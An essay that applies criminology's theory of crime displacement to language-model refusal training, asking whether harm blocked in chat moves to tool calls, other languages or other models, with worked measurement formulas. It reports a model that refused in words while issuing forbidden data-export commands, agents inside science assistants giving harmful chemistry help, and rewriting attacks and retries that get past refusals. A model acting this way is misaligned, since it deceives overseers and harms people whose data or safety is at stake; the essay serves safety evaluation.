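# Does suppressing a harmful behaviour in a language model displace it, as blocking a crime can displace crime?

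## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the companies behind them train the models to refuse requests they judge harmful, such as those for help with a weapon or for a stranger's medical file. This training may prevent the harm, or it may only move it elsewhere. Criminologists have argued for about fifty years over whether locks, cameras and police patrols prevent crime or only move it, which they call crime displacement.

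Suppose a chatbot refuses a person's request for a patient's private records, and the person then asks an office assistant that runs on the same model but can also query the clinic's database. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, staged situations like the second one, using mock software and invented records. In one of them, a user pressed a model for protected clinical data. The model politely refused in writing, citing "data protection protocols", and anyone who read only that reply would have scored it as safe. In the same exchange, however, the model issued commands to query the clinical data and export a document, with settings that the rules forbade.

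If the model would have issued the same commands before it was trained to refuse, the harm has not moved from its words to its commands. Critics of crime prevention used to assume that blocking a crime would displace it. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) summarised the conventional view that physical obstacles merely suppress an impulse to offend, which will then show itself on some other occasion and perhaps do more damage. The main question here is whether the harm moved or was there all along, and answering it requires some terms.

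### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until it predicts that text well. This first stage does not single out harmful requests. Refusal training is later training that makes the model decline requests judged harmful.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, describe the two usual methods. In supervised training, developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a safe answer to each, and adjust the parameters to make the safe answer more probable. In the second method, which often follows the first, developers take two candidate answers to the same request, mark one as better, and adjust the parameters to favour it. In a common variant, a separate program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more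 likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusals learned in these ways tend to be short stock phrases, an apology followed by a statement of inability, and depend little on what the user asked.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how models have traditionally been trained to learn a "refusal boundary", complying fully or refusing outright depending on what the user seems to intend. This boundary works poorly when the purpose of a request is unclear. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, which could be for a holiday show or a bomb. With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI introduced training based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent, so that the model can help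 in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. The refusal boundary matters for displacement because a user who can disguise their purpose can get around it.

The training examples also come in a particular form, very often a typed request in a common language. How the model responds to other forms depends on how far the training generalises, which developers can test but can't fully control.

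These forms are channels, the ways a harmful request can reach a model or a harmful result can leave it: plain text, another language, an image, a tool call. A tool call is a structured command that a model uses to make other software act, for example to query a database or change a file. An agent is a model that can use tools and works on a task over several steps. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, use "channel" for two of these forms, conversation and tool calls. They note that a refusal in conversation has to tell the user that something should not happen, but with tools the model must also not produce the command. In the opening case, the model told the user this but still produced the command.

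A channel's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests in it that the model carries out. It is the simplest measure of how well the channel is guarded.

### Situational crime prevention and the five forms of displacement

In criminology, situational crime prevention reduces a specific crime by changing the setting rather than the offender's character. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) gives the standard definition, which has three parts. The measures target highly specific forms of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They also make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. Examples include baggage screening against hijackers and security screens on post office counters.

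That last feature drew the objection that offenders whose motives are unchanged will simply offend elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a guide that tells police analysts not to be discouraged by "displacement doomsters", traces this objection to the assumption that offenders are compelled to offend whatever stands in their way, because an urge builds up or because a drug habit or way of life requires a certain income. If that assumption is right, blocking one crime must produce another. Otherwise, displacement may or may not happen, depending on the drawbacks and rewards of the next crime for the offender.

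Refusal training fits this scheme if we treat the user as the offender. The model is then part of the setting, and a refusal makes a harmful result harder to get without changing what the user wants. The scheme fits poorly if we treat the model as the offender, because training changes the model itself, which looks more like reforming an offender than fitting a lock.

Criminologists usually distinguish five forms of displacement, a list that goes back to Thomas Reppetto in 1976. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, illustrates three of them with a scheme that gates alleys to stop burglars from entering houses at the back. The table extends this example to all five forms and uses the patient's records as the example in the other column.

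| Form | Burglars, after the gates go up | Users, after a model refuses to produce a patient's records |
|---|---|---|
| Place | burgle a district without gates | take the request to another company's model |
| Time | come when the gates stand open | no close counterpart |
| Target | burgle businesses instead of homes | ask for the records of someone the model guards less carefully |
| Method | go in at the front | reword the request, translate it, put it in an image, or send it through an assistant with tools |
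| Type of crime | rob people in the street nearby | ask for a message that impersonates the patient's doctor |

Method is the closest match. Place needs some interpretation, because people don't physically go to a language model. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, propose that online "places" include websites, services and pieces of software, each with a location, a state and a function. By that definition, a second model is a second place. The most important such places are probably open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run on their own machine. The same model with a database attached would also count as a new place, so the line between place and method is partly a convention. It is cleaner to count a change of model as a change of place, and a change of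 channel within one model as a change of method.

Displacement in time has almost no counterpart in language models. A model with fixed parameters is no more likely to comply with a harmful request at one hour than at another. A user might wait for a new version or go back to an old one, but that is a change of model.

The forms of displacement can also combine. Hesseling observes in *Displacement* that a burglar may change neighbourhood, technique and time of day all at once. A user can just as easily translate a request and take it to a different model.

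### Displacement, diffusion and the gap that was always there

Hesseling uses the criminologist Thomas Gabor's definition of displacement as a change in offenders' behaviour, by illegitimate means, that is designed to get round a preventive measure. This fits a burglar or a determined user, but not a training procedure, which has no intentions. A definition that covers all these cases has to drop the intention and keep the cause, so displacement here means a rise in harm by one route caused by blocking another. For example, when New York police made it harder to sell drugs at the kerb in the early 1990s by sending narcotics teams into areas with heavy dealing, dealers moved their sales into the foyers of apartment buildings, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

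A measure can also reduce harm that it does not target. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), and described it as the spread of a measure's good influence beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets. In the same terms as displacement, diffusion is a fall in harm by routes that the measure did not target, caused by the measure. In one of their examples, a university installed cameras over some of its car parks, and thefts fell equally in those the cameras did not cover. The counterpart for a model would be refusal training in English that also lowers compliance with harmful requests in Swahili.

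The third outcome, a coverage gap, is easy to mistake for the first. It is a route that the measure never reached, where harm continues at its earlier rate. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, closed down a street-corner marijuana market. Some officials said the dealers had moved to a nearby corner, but other officers found that the dealers there sold heroin and that none had come from the marijuana market. The heroin trade was also smaller and older than the one the police had closed. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, officials may have made the mistake because complaints about the marijuana market had drawn attention to drug corners in general. Researchers could easily make a similar mistake with models if they turn to tool calls once chat looks safe, find harm there, and assume it has just arrived.

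Measuring the second channel only after training cannot show whether the harmful behaviour was displaced. Suppose that after refusal training, a model carries out 5 of every 100 harmful requests in chat and 50 of every 100 through tools. If the figure for tools was 30 before the training, and the training caused the rise, this is displacement. If it was 50, this is a coverage gap. If it was 80, and the training caused the fall, this is a diffusion of benefits, because the training also reduced the behaviour in a channel it did not target. Rodríguez and colleagues compared channels at one moment, holding the model and the content of the request fixed and varying only the channel. Such a comparison can establish that the channels differ, but not which of these histories produced the difference, however large it is.

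A measurement from before the training is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because developers change many things between versions of a model, and any of them might raise compliance in the second channel. Hesseling makes the same criticism of crime studies that attribute a rise in a neighbouring district to displacement, when the offender population or the general trend may have changed. Guerette's remedy is a control area that is similar to the treated one but unaffected by the measure. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a second model given all the same training except the refusal training.

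The amount of harm in a channel depends on how many harmful requests arrive there as well as how often the model complies, so the compliance rate alone can miss displacement. If the model complies with 50 in 100 harmful requests through tools both before and after training, and refusals in chat send 1,000 extra harmful requests to the tool channel, the model carries out 500 more of them there. The training has then displaced harm without changing how the model handles tools. A coverage gap makes this displacement possible, but is not itself displacement.

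Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less damage than the original, and malign when it does more. Guerette's example of benign displacement is a robber who turns to petty theft. A shift in harmful behaviour from chat to tool use would tend to be malign, because people can filter or ignore a harmful text, as Cartagena and Teixeira note, while a forbidden command may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

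### Who or what does the moving

With burglary there is only one candidate: the burglar. With language models there are three.

Displacement by users is the most familiar kind. A person who meets a refusal can give up, rephrase, switch to another language or open a different model. Harm can move this way without any change in the refusing model, and the evidence for it is in records of what people request next. Guerette distinguishes displacement from offender replacement, in which new offenders take the place of those who were arrested or gave up. The same distinction applies to language models. If harmful tool calls multiply because many more people now use agents, refusals in chat did not cause that growth.

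The second candidate is the training process. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities must add up to one. Training that makes one answer less likely therefore makes others more likely, so in this narrow sense displacement always occurs. It is an open question whether the probability goes to refusals and harmless answers, as the developers intend, or to some other harmful behaviour that the training examples did not penalise. This can happen without any user trying to cause it. To detect it, researchers must give the model the same requests before and after training, and check other behaviours as well as the one the training aimed to remove.

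The third case is an agent pursuing a task. If an agent is told to gather everything on the patients in a drug trial and its query to the patient database is blocked, it may stop, or it may look for the same information in another file. Cartagena and Teixeira included this kind of block in some of their tests, using software that rejects a forbidden tool call and returns a denial message to the model. This obstacle is situational because it changes the agent's surroundings and leaves its parameters alone, and the model is in the burglar's position. Whether the model chooses another route in the way a burglar does is a separate question. Displacement would show in the agent's actions if it took the second route more often when the first was blocked than when it was open.

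## How displacement is measured in a city and in a language model

To find out whether a measure has moved crime, criminologists count crimes in at least three areas before and after the measure starts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* explains the purpose of each area. The treated area is where the police or the city act. The neighbouring area is where crime would probably go if it moved. The control area, which the measure does not affect, shows how crime would have changed without the measure. The treated "area" can also be a group of shops, Friday and Saturday evenings, or a subway system with the buses as its neighbour. Researchers can use the same design on the channels of a language model.

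### The weighted displacement quotient

Three areas and two periods give six counts. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to combine them. In the formula, R is the treated area (police guides call it the response area), D is the neighbour, C is the control, and the small letters b and a mean before and after:

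WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Dividing each count by the control area's count for the same period removes any change that the whole city shared. The denominator is then the change in the treated area, which is negative if the measure worked, and the numerator is the change in the neighbouring area, which is positive if crime rose there. So a successful measure that displaced crime has a negative quotient, and one whose benefits spread has a positive quotient. At −0.5, the rise in the neighbouring area is half as large as the fall in the treated area, and below −1 it is larger than the fall. If the treated area did not improve, analysts leave the quotient out because there is no success to compare with the neighbouring area's change.

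The quotient is a ratio, so it doesn't tell a police chief how many crimes the measure prevented. For that, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives a second formula, the total net effect (TNE):

TNE = [Rb × (Ca/Cb) − Ra] + [Db × (Ca/Cb) − Da]

Each bracket is the number of crimes the area would have had if it had followed the control's trend, minus the actual number.

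Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rise from 50 to 60 next door, while the control area stays at 200. The quotient is (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.50), or −0.25. The total net effect is 40 − 10, or 30 burglaries prevented, so the intervention was worthwhile even though some crime moved next door.

Now suppose that burglaries in the control area fell from 200 to 160, and leave the other four counts as they were. Without the measure, we would then have expected 80 burglaries in the treated area and 40 in the neighbouring area. The treated area had 20 fewer than expected and the neighbouring area had 20 more, so the quotient is −1 and the total net effect is zero. The same fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area can therefore accompany a net reduction in burglaries or no net change, depending on the two counts from the control area.

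### Telling a change from chance

Crime counts go up and down by themselves, and the quotient has no standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone would move a result. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replaced the ratios with subtraction. Their weighted displacement difference (WDD) needs a fourth area, a control for the neighbour:

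WDD = (change in treated area − change in its control) + (change in neighbour − change in its control)

In their example, crime falls by 10 in the treated area (from 30 to 20) and by 5 in its control area (from 30 to 25). It rises by 2 in the neighbouring area (from 10 to 12) and by 1 in that area's control (from 11 to 12). The result is −10 + 5 + 2 − 1 = −4, or four fewer crimes than expected from the changes in the control areas.

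To get a standard error, Wheeler and Ratcliffe assume that crimes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a single count is an estimate of its own variance. Variances of independent counts add up, so the standard error of the WDD is the square root of the sum of all eight counts. In the example, the counts sum to 150 and the standard error is about 12. The drop of four is a third of the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

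The test needs large crime counts to detect an effect. A result has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, though Wheeler and Ratcliffe count anything beyond 1.3 standard errors as weak evidence. The earlier example, with 30 burglaries prevented, would fall just short of 1.3 if its two controls stayed at 100 and 50 throughout. *New paper*, a blog post on the test (Wheeler, 2018), gives an example in which each area has about 20 crimes and a measure must prevent 15 to yield weak evidence. Splitting a year's crimes into months doesn't help, because the test's power depends on the total counts (Wheeler, *Poisson designs and Minimum Detectable Effects*). Crimes also tend to cluster, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula's.

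Low counts make the quotient imprecise, and they can also make it enormous, because its denominator can come close to zero. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, calculated it for public housing estates that the American government was paying to rebuild. At one site in Washington, property crime barely changed relative to the control area in the first year of rebuilding, so the denominator was −0.03 and the quotients for two rings around the site were −46 and −60. For all crime at the same site, comparing the 12 months before rebuilding with the first 12 months of rebuilding gave quotients of 0.91 and 1.62, which indicate diffusion. Comparing 18 months on each side gave −0.71 and −1.18, which indicate displacement. Cahill recommends the quotient as a descriptive first step, and these results give little support for using it as more than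 that.

Subtraction can mislead when the treated and control areas start with very different counts. If crime falls from 100 to 90 in the treated area and from 10 to 9 in the control, both fell by a tenth, yet by the WDD the intervention prevented nine crimes. Wheeler and Ratcliffe therefore ask for control areas with similar counts. Wilson (2022), in *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations*, uses ratios instead, and a comparison of proportional changes would find no effect here. Wheeler notes that this ratio is undefined if any count is zero. A zero count is rare for burglary in a district but quite possible for a model that has just learned to refuse.

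### A before-and-after test for a model

Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for other people's private records. The numbers in this example are invented. Before and after the training, researchers give the model the same 1,000 such requests, once in plain chat and once with tools attached. Chat is the treated area and tool use is the neighbouring area. The control is 1,000 requests from a category of harm that the training did not target, such as selling counterfeit goods. The model carries out 500 of these both before and after the training.

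The number of requests the model carries out in chat falls from 400 to 50 after the training. The model carried out 300 requests through tools before the training, and the table shows three possible results afterwards.

| Carried out through tools | WDQ | Total net effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, then 300 | 0 | 350 | coverage gap |
| 300, then 240 | +0.17 | 410 | diffusion of benefits |
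| 300, then 370 | −0.2 | 280 | displacement |

In the last row, the training adds one harmful tool action for every five harmful chat answers it removes, so it prevents far more harmful behaviour than it displaces.

To test whether a rise from 300 to 370 is more than chance, suppose the control category also stays at 500 through tools. Wheeler and Ratcliffe's formula then gives a standard error of about 41, and the rise is only 1.7 times that. The formula overstates the uncertainty here, because the number of successes in a fixed 1,000 tries varies less than a count with no ceiling. The usual formula for proportions gives about 31, which makes the rise 2.3 standard errors. Using the same requests both times should narrow the uncertainty further. Researchers who test models can also write more requests to get a larger sample, an option the police don't have with crimes.

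Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran a two-channel test on seven open-weight models. They gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and asked it to use a particular page for a harmful task. The model could call the tool or answer without it, and they scored the harm in both cases:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

One model, Mistral-7B, called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, so an evaluator who counted only harm that followed a call would have put its harm rate at 7.8%. But it gave harmful answers to most of the other requests from its internal knowledge, and its full harm rate was 67.2%.

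Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse in plain text, and measured whether they still called the tool. In three combinations of model and training method, the model made harmful calls less often but kept using the tool for harmless requests. This is diffusion from the treated channel (text) to an untreated one (tool calls), though some harmful calls remained. The check on harmless requests matters because a model that had stopped using tools altogether would also make fewer harmful calls.

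A comparison can also hold the model fixed and change the software around it. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five research assistants that give a model instructions and scientific tools. Alone, the model gave harmful help with 2% of the requests when they were put directly. Inside three of the assistants it did so with 20%, 24% and 72%, and inside the other two the rate hardly changed. Lee and colleagues can attribute the difference to the assistants because they compared each one with the model alone. They did not vary the refusal training, so their result is not evidence that refusals displaced the harm.

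### When users try again

In all these tests, the researchers set the number of requests in each channel, so the results leave out users who go elsewhere after a refusal. We can include them by assuming that users move in the case shown in the table's first row, where the model's behaviour through tools does not change at all.

Suppose each of the 1,000 requests comes from a different user. After the training, the model refuses 350 users whom it would have helped in chat before. If a share r of them try the tool channel, and the model complies there at rate s, the displaced share is r × s. With r and s both at 0.3, 105 people try again and about 32 succeed, which is 9% of the 350. The before-and-after test would have shown no displacement, which would have been correct as a description of the model.

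People can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s at 0.3 and ten attempts, this is about 97%. If r, the share of people who keep trying after the first refusal, is also 0.3, the displaced share rises to 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%. The displaced share can never exceed r, because people who give up after the first refusal displace nothing.

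The weak assumption is that attempts are independent. A model with a 30% compliance rate might comply with every request three times in ten, at random, or it might always comply with 30% of the requests and never with the rest. Ten attempts at a request will almost always get the first model to comply at least once. With the second model, ten attempts work no better than one, and the displaced share stays at 9%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens between these extremes. For any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across many tasks can improve much more slowly, because a few very hard tasks still fail after many attempts.

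Real models seem to lie closer to the second extreme when the user only repeats the same words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, across four settings of the randomness in their answers. At every setting, the models complied at least 3% of the time on average. If each attempt had independently had a 3% chance of success, about 46% of the pairs of request and model would have had at least one success in 20 attempts. Larsen found one for 454 of 3,504 pairs, or 13%. A quarter of the runs used the least random setting, where a model's decision seldom changes, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Compliance was therefore concentrated in a minority of pairs, and among these the median expected wait for a first success was two attempts.

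A formula with a constant s, however, understates what a skilled user can do, because a user who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies. It succeeded with 2% of the requests against GPT-5.5 alone and 60% against the same model inside an assistant called CACTUS. For requests put directly, the assistant had raised the harmful share by only four points.

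The average s for the tool channel may also be too low for the 350 newly refused users, because the model may be more willing to carry out through tools the requests it used to carry out in chat. Researchers can check this by measuring s on those 350 requests alone. The value of r has to come from records of real users, because no experiment on a model can measure it.

### What can spoil the test

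Researchers can easily miss displacement if they look in the wrong neighbouring area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing asks them to explain why they expect crime to move to the area they choose, and to choose one of suitable size. Ten extra burglaries are easy to see in a neighbourhood that had 50, but not in a borough that had 5,000. Similarly, a model's average rate of harmful behaviour over 40 languages can hide a rise in one of them. Crime can also move further than expected. At a second Washington site, Cahill mapped the places where crime was densest, and by 2008 most of them seemed to lie beyond the outer ring, 2,000 feet from the estate.

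It is harder to choose a control for a model than for a city, because a control district can be miles away, while all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separated the signal specific to one category of harm from the signal that harmful requests share in the internal activity of three models. Even after this separation, the specific signal could strengthen the shared one at later stages of processing. Training a model to refuse one kind of request may therefore make it refuse others, including those in the control category.

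Suppose the training in the invented example spills over to the control, which falls from 500 to 250, while chat still falls from 400 to 50 and tools stay at 300. The quotient is now −1 and the total net effect is zero. A coverage gap looks like complete displacement, and the training appears to have achieved nothing, because its benefits also reached the control. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* warns the police of this error and gives two remedies from Bowers and Johnson. One is to draw two rings around the treated area and use the inner ring as the neighbour and the outer as the control. The other is to choose control areas far from both the treated area and its neighbour. Nothing inside a single model is reliably beyond the training's reach, so a second model trained without the refusal examples is a better control. Developers can make one,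 but outside researchers usually can't unless they run the training themselves on an open-weight model.

Small samples and inconsistent grading add noise. With 50 requests, as in the chemistry study, a change of two or four percentage points reflects only one or two requests and means very little. A model may also answer the same request differently from one run to the next. In Larsen's study, a single run of one model matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs for 92.5% of the requests. Two of the study's graders, which were language models, gave the same label to 89% of the answers they both read. If researchers change the grader or the randomness setting between measurements, they can produce an apparent displacement of several points without any change in the model.

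Some harm moves to places where nobody counts it. At the second Washington site, nearly all of Cahill's quotients pointed to diffusion, yet housing staff believed that drug dealers had moved a few blocks away to keep their customers. Both can be true, because the police data covered only the serious offences that the FBI calls Part I, which exclude drug dealing. Cahill also had no information on where the former residents went, and so could not count any crime that moved with them across the city. The nearest equivalent for language models is a user who gives up on a company's chatbot and runs an open-weight model at home, where no company keeps a log. Harm can also be missed within one conversation, which is why Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's words and its tool calls separately.

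Finally, a count treats every harmful act as equal. Measuring how harmful a model's answers are, instead of how many harmful requests it complies with, can even reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a small model through further training on ordinary instructions and found that it complied with more of the test requests while its answers became less harmful. Yuan and colleagues used training that grades answers by their content, penalising unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. They report that the remaining failures were less severe, an improvement that a count of failures would miss.

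Criminologists can weight crimes by the damage they do, and *wdd*, a program that runs Wheeler and Ratcliffe's test, has a function for combining several crimes in this way. In the displacement row of the table, the training removed 350 harmful answers from chat and added 70 harmful actions through tools. If a harmful action does as much damage as five harmful answers, the two changes cancel out. If it does more, the training has increased the total damage, even though there are 280 fewer harmful acts.

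## What offenders do when a crime is made harder

### A fixed drive or a choice

Whether blocking a crime displaces it depends largely on why people offend. Early critics of situational prevention assumed that a fixed drive compels offenders. If so, an obstacle can only move crime. Criminologists call this view hydraulic because it treats crime like water under pressure, which finds another way out.

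The criminologist Nick Tilley tests this view by asking what would happen if all existing security measures disappeared. Almost anyone would expect crime to rise. If so, those measures must prevent some crime rather than just move it around. This argument rules out complete displacement everywhere, but it doesn't show how much crime another lock would prevent in a city that already has millions of them.

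*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) explains offending as a rational choice rather than the result of a drive. In this account, offenders weigh what a crime offers against the effort and risk, often quickly and with poor information. Each kind of crime has its own "choice-structuring properties", its combination of opportunities, drawbacks and benefits. For shoplifting, these might include small gains, little skill and no confrontation. An offender who can no longer commit one crime will switch to another only if it has similar properties and its rewards justify the extra effort and risk. Someone who occasionally steals an item from the local supermarket probably won't travel to a distant one when security tightens, and is even less likely to take up robbery.

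The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives three predictors of displacement that fit this account. The first is motivation, since people who offend for a living, or to pay for drugs, are more likely to switch than people who offend when they happen to see a chance. The second is familiarity. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original crime, which criminologists call familiarity decay. The third is a suitable opportunity nearby. Even a determined offender needs time to scout new territory or learn a new technique, and a drug dealer's rivals may already hold the next corner.

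The rational-choice account predicts a lot of displacement wherever switching is easy, and rewording a refused request to a chatbot takes no travel, little skill and a few seconds.

Hesseling describes two police operations in London that show how much motivation can matter. In Finsbury Park, police patrols and road closures almost ended street prostitution, with very little sign that it moved. Many of the women there had little commitment to the trade, and some came in by train for the day. A similar operation in another part of London moved prostitution to other streets and, to some extent, other hours, because the women there were more committed.

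Interviews with burglars are also evidence against a fixed drive, though not overwhelming evidence. In one study of 128 imprisoned burglars that Hesseling reviews, about half had at some point been unable to complete a burglary. Of these, 43% said they had committed the crime elsewhere, and 41% said they had given up, at least for a while. Dutch burglars were more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72% chose another one. Hesseling notes that these interviews cover highly committed offenders, so the average offender probably switches less often.

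Drug addicts are a harder case for the rational-choice account because they seem to need a certain income whatever the obstacles. But when a dog or a watchful neighbour put them off a house, a group of 30 addicted burglars gave up the burglary about as often as they found another house. When they gave up, they borrowed money, sold something they owned or went shoplifting. Shoplifting is still displacement, but to a less serious crime.

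### Gas, steering locks and motorcycle helmets

Suicide seems to come from a strong inner drive if any act does, so criminologists have used it to test the theory. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide from household gas in England and Wales. In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found that suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries.

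Gas accounted for about 2,300 suicides in 1963, 40% of the total, and for almost none by 1975. The yearly total fell by about 2,000, so suicides by all other means rose by only a few hundred. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that if removing an opportunity prevents even an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should prevent crime too.

Scotland and the Netherlands also detoxified their gas, but their overall suicide rates did not fall in the same way. Clarke and Mayhew argued in a later study that suicide was rising in both countries for other reasons, which hid the benefit. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester reports later analyses that found evidence of displacement in the Netherlands but none apparent in Scotland. The disagreement is over how many people in the Netherlands would have died if the gas had stayed the same, which nobody can observe.

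Findings about suicide also may not apply to crime. A suicidal crisis can pass, so an obstacle that only delays a person may save their life. Delay is less likely to prevent a theft, because a thief who needs money today will probably need it again next week.

The best-known case of nearly complete displacement is car theft in Britain, which required steering-column locks on new cars from the start of the 1970s. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed. Thieves had turned to older cars, whose risk of theft almost doubled, according to Hesseling. Older cars without locks were close to a perfect substitute because they were parked on the same streets and thieves could steal them the same way as before. Over a longer period, the locks do seem to have reduced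 theft for temporary use, presumably because the unprotected cars gradually wore out.

In West Germany, by contrast, making motorcycles harder to steal displaced little theft to cars or bicycles. From 1980 the police fined riders without a helmet, so a thief who came without one was easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts were slightly lower at the end than at the start. Even if displacement caused the whole rise in car theft, only six more cars were stolen for every 100 fewer motorcycles. Cars are harder to get into than motorcycles, and a bicycle is a poor substitute for a young man who wants an exciting ride or has several miles to travel home.

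These cases seem to have turned out differently because of what each measure left uncovered. The gas changed for every household and the helmet rule applied to every motorcycle, but the steering locks protected only new cars. Hesseling likewise noticed that, in the studies that found no displacement, most of the measures covered a whole neighbourhood, city or country. If this is right, a developer who trains a model to refuse in one channel should worry most about other channels that give the user the same result for the same effort.

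Offenders can also switch to a method that works less well. After 1,300 London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts increased because robbers switched to other methods, mostly threatening staff with guns from the far side of the screen, though a few tried sledgehammers. An evaluator who counted only successful robberies would have seen very little of this displacement to new methods.

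### What the reviews found

Hesseling reviewed 55 studies in 1994 and found no displacement in 22 and some in the other 33, usually limited in scope. Hesseling writes that no study reported complete displacement. That claim is hard to reconcile with the steering-lock case, or with another study in the same review, in which more crime in a neighbouring area cancelled out the gains from extra police in one New York precinct.

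*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many evaluators had looked for several forms of displacement, or looked more than once, which gave 572 observations. The table shows how often the evaluators found displacement or diffusion.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
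|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Diffusion is at least as common as displacement in the bottom row, which people often cite, only because that row includes changes of place. Of the other 300 observations, 84 found displacement and 52 found diffusion. For changes of method, the closest counterpart to rewording a request, 11 found displacement and 6 found diffusion, and few of those evaluations could measure such changes reliably. Evaluators may also look for the rarer forms mainly when they already suspect them, which would raise the displacement figures.

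The 26% is the share of observations in which evaluators found any displacement, whatever its size, so it doesn't measure how much crime moved. To estimate the amount, Guerette and Bowers calculated the weighted displacement quotient for the 13 studies with enough data. On average, any displacement to nearby places was smaller than the reduction in crime in the treated area.

Diffusion occurs partly because offenders often don't know where a measure ends. A bus company in northern England put live or dummy cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers and publicised them, and officials visited local schools. Vandalism fell across the fleet, and most children believed that most of the buses had cameras. Offenders may also decide that a crime is no longer worth the trouble, even where nothing has changed.

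Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies of police operations in particular areas, 16 of which had the data needed to pool their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the target areas without rising significantly nearby, and diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and pooled the results of 20. Crime again fell in the target areas, but there was no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

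These results are strong evidence against the hydraulic view, which predicts that crime will rise elsewhere whenever a measure works. They are weaker evidence that displacement is small, because a non-significant change may be zero or too small for the studies to detect.

### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most of the studies in these reviews were designed to test whether a measure worked, and checked for displacement secondarily. *Does crime just move around the corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed to measure displacement itself. Police cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution while the researchers monitored two surrounding zones. They found diffusion in both zones, where general disorder also fell. Offenders gave several reasons for not moving, including the danger of working in areas that belonged to others.

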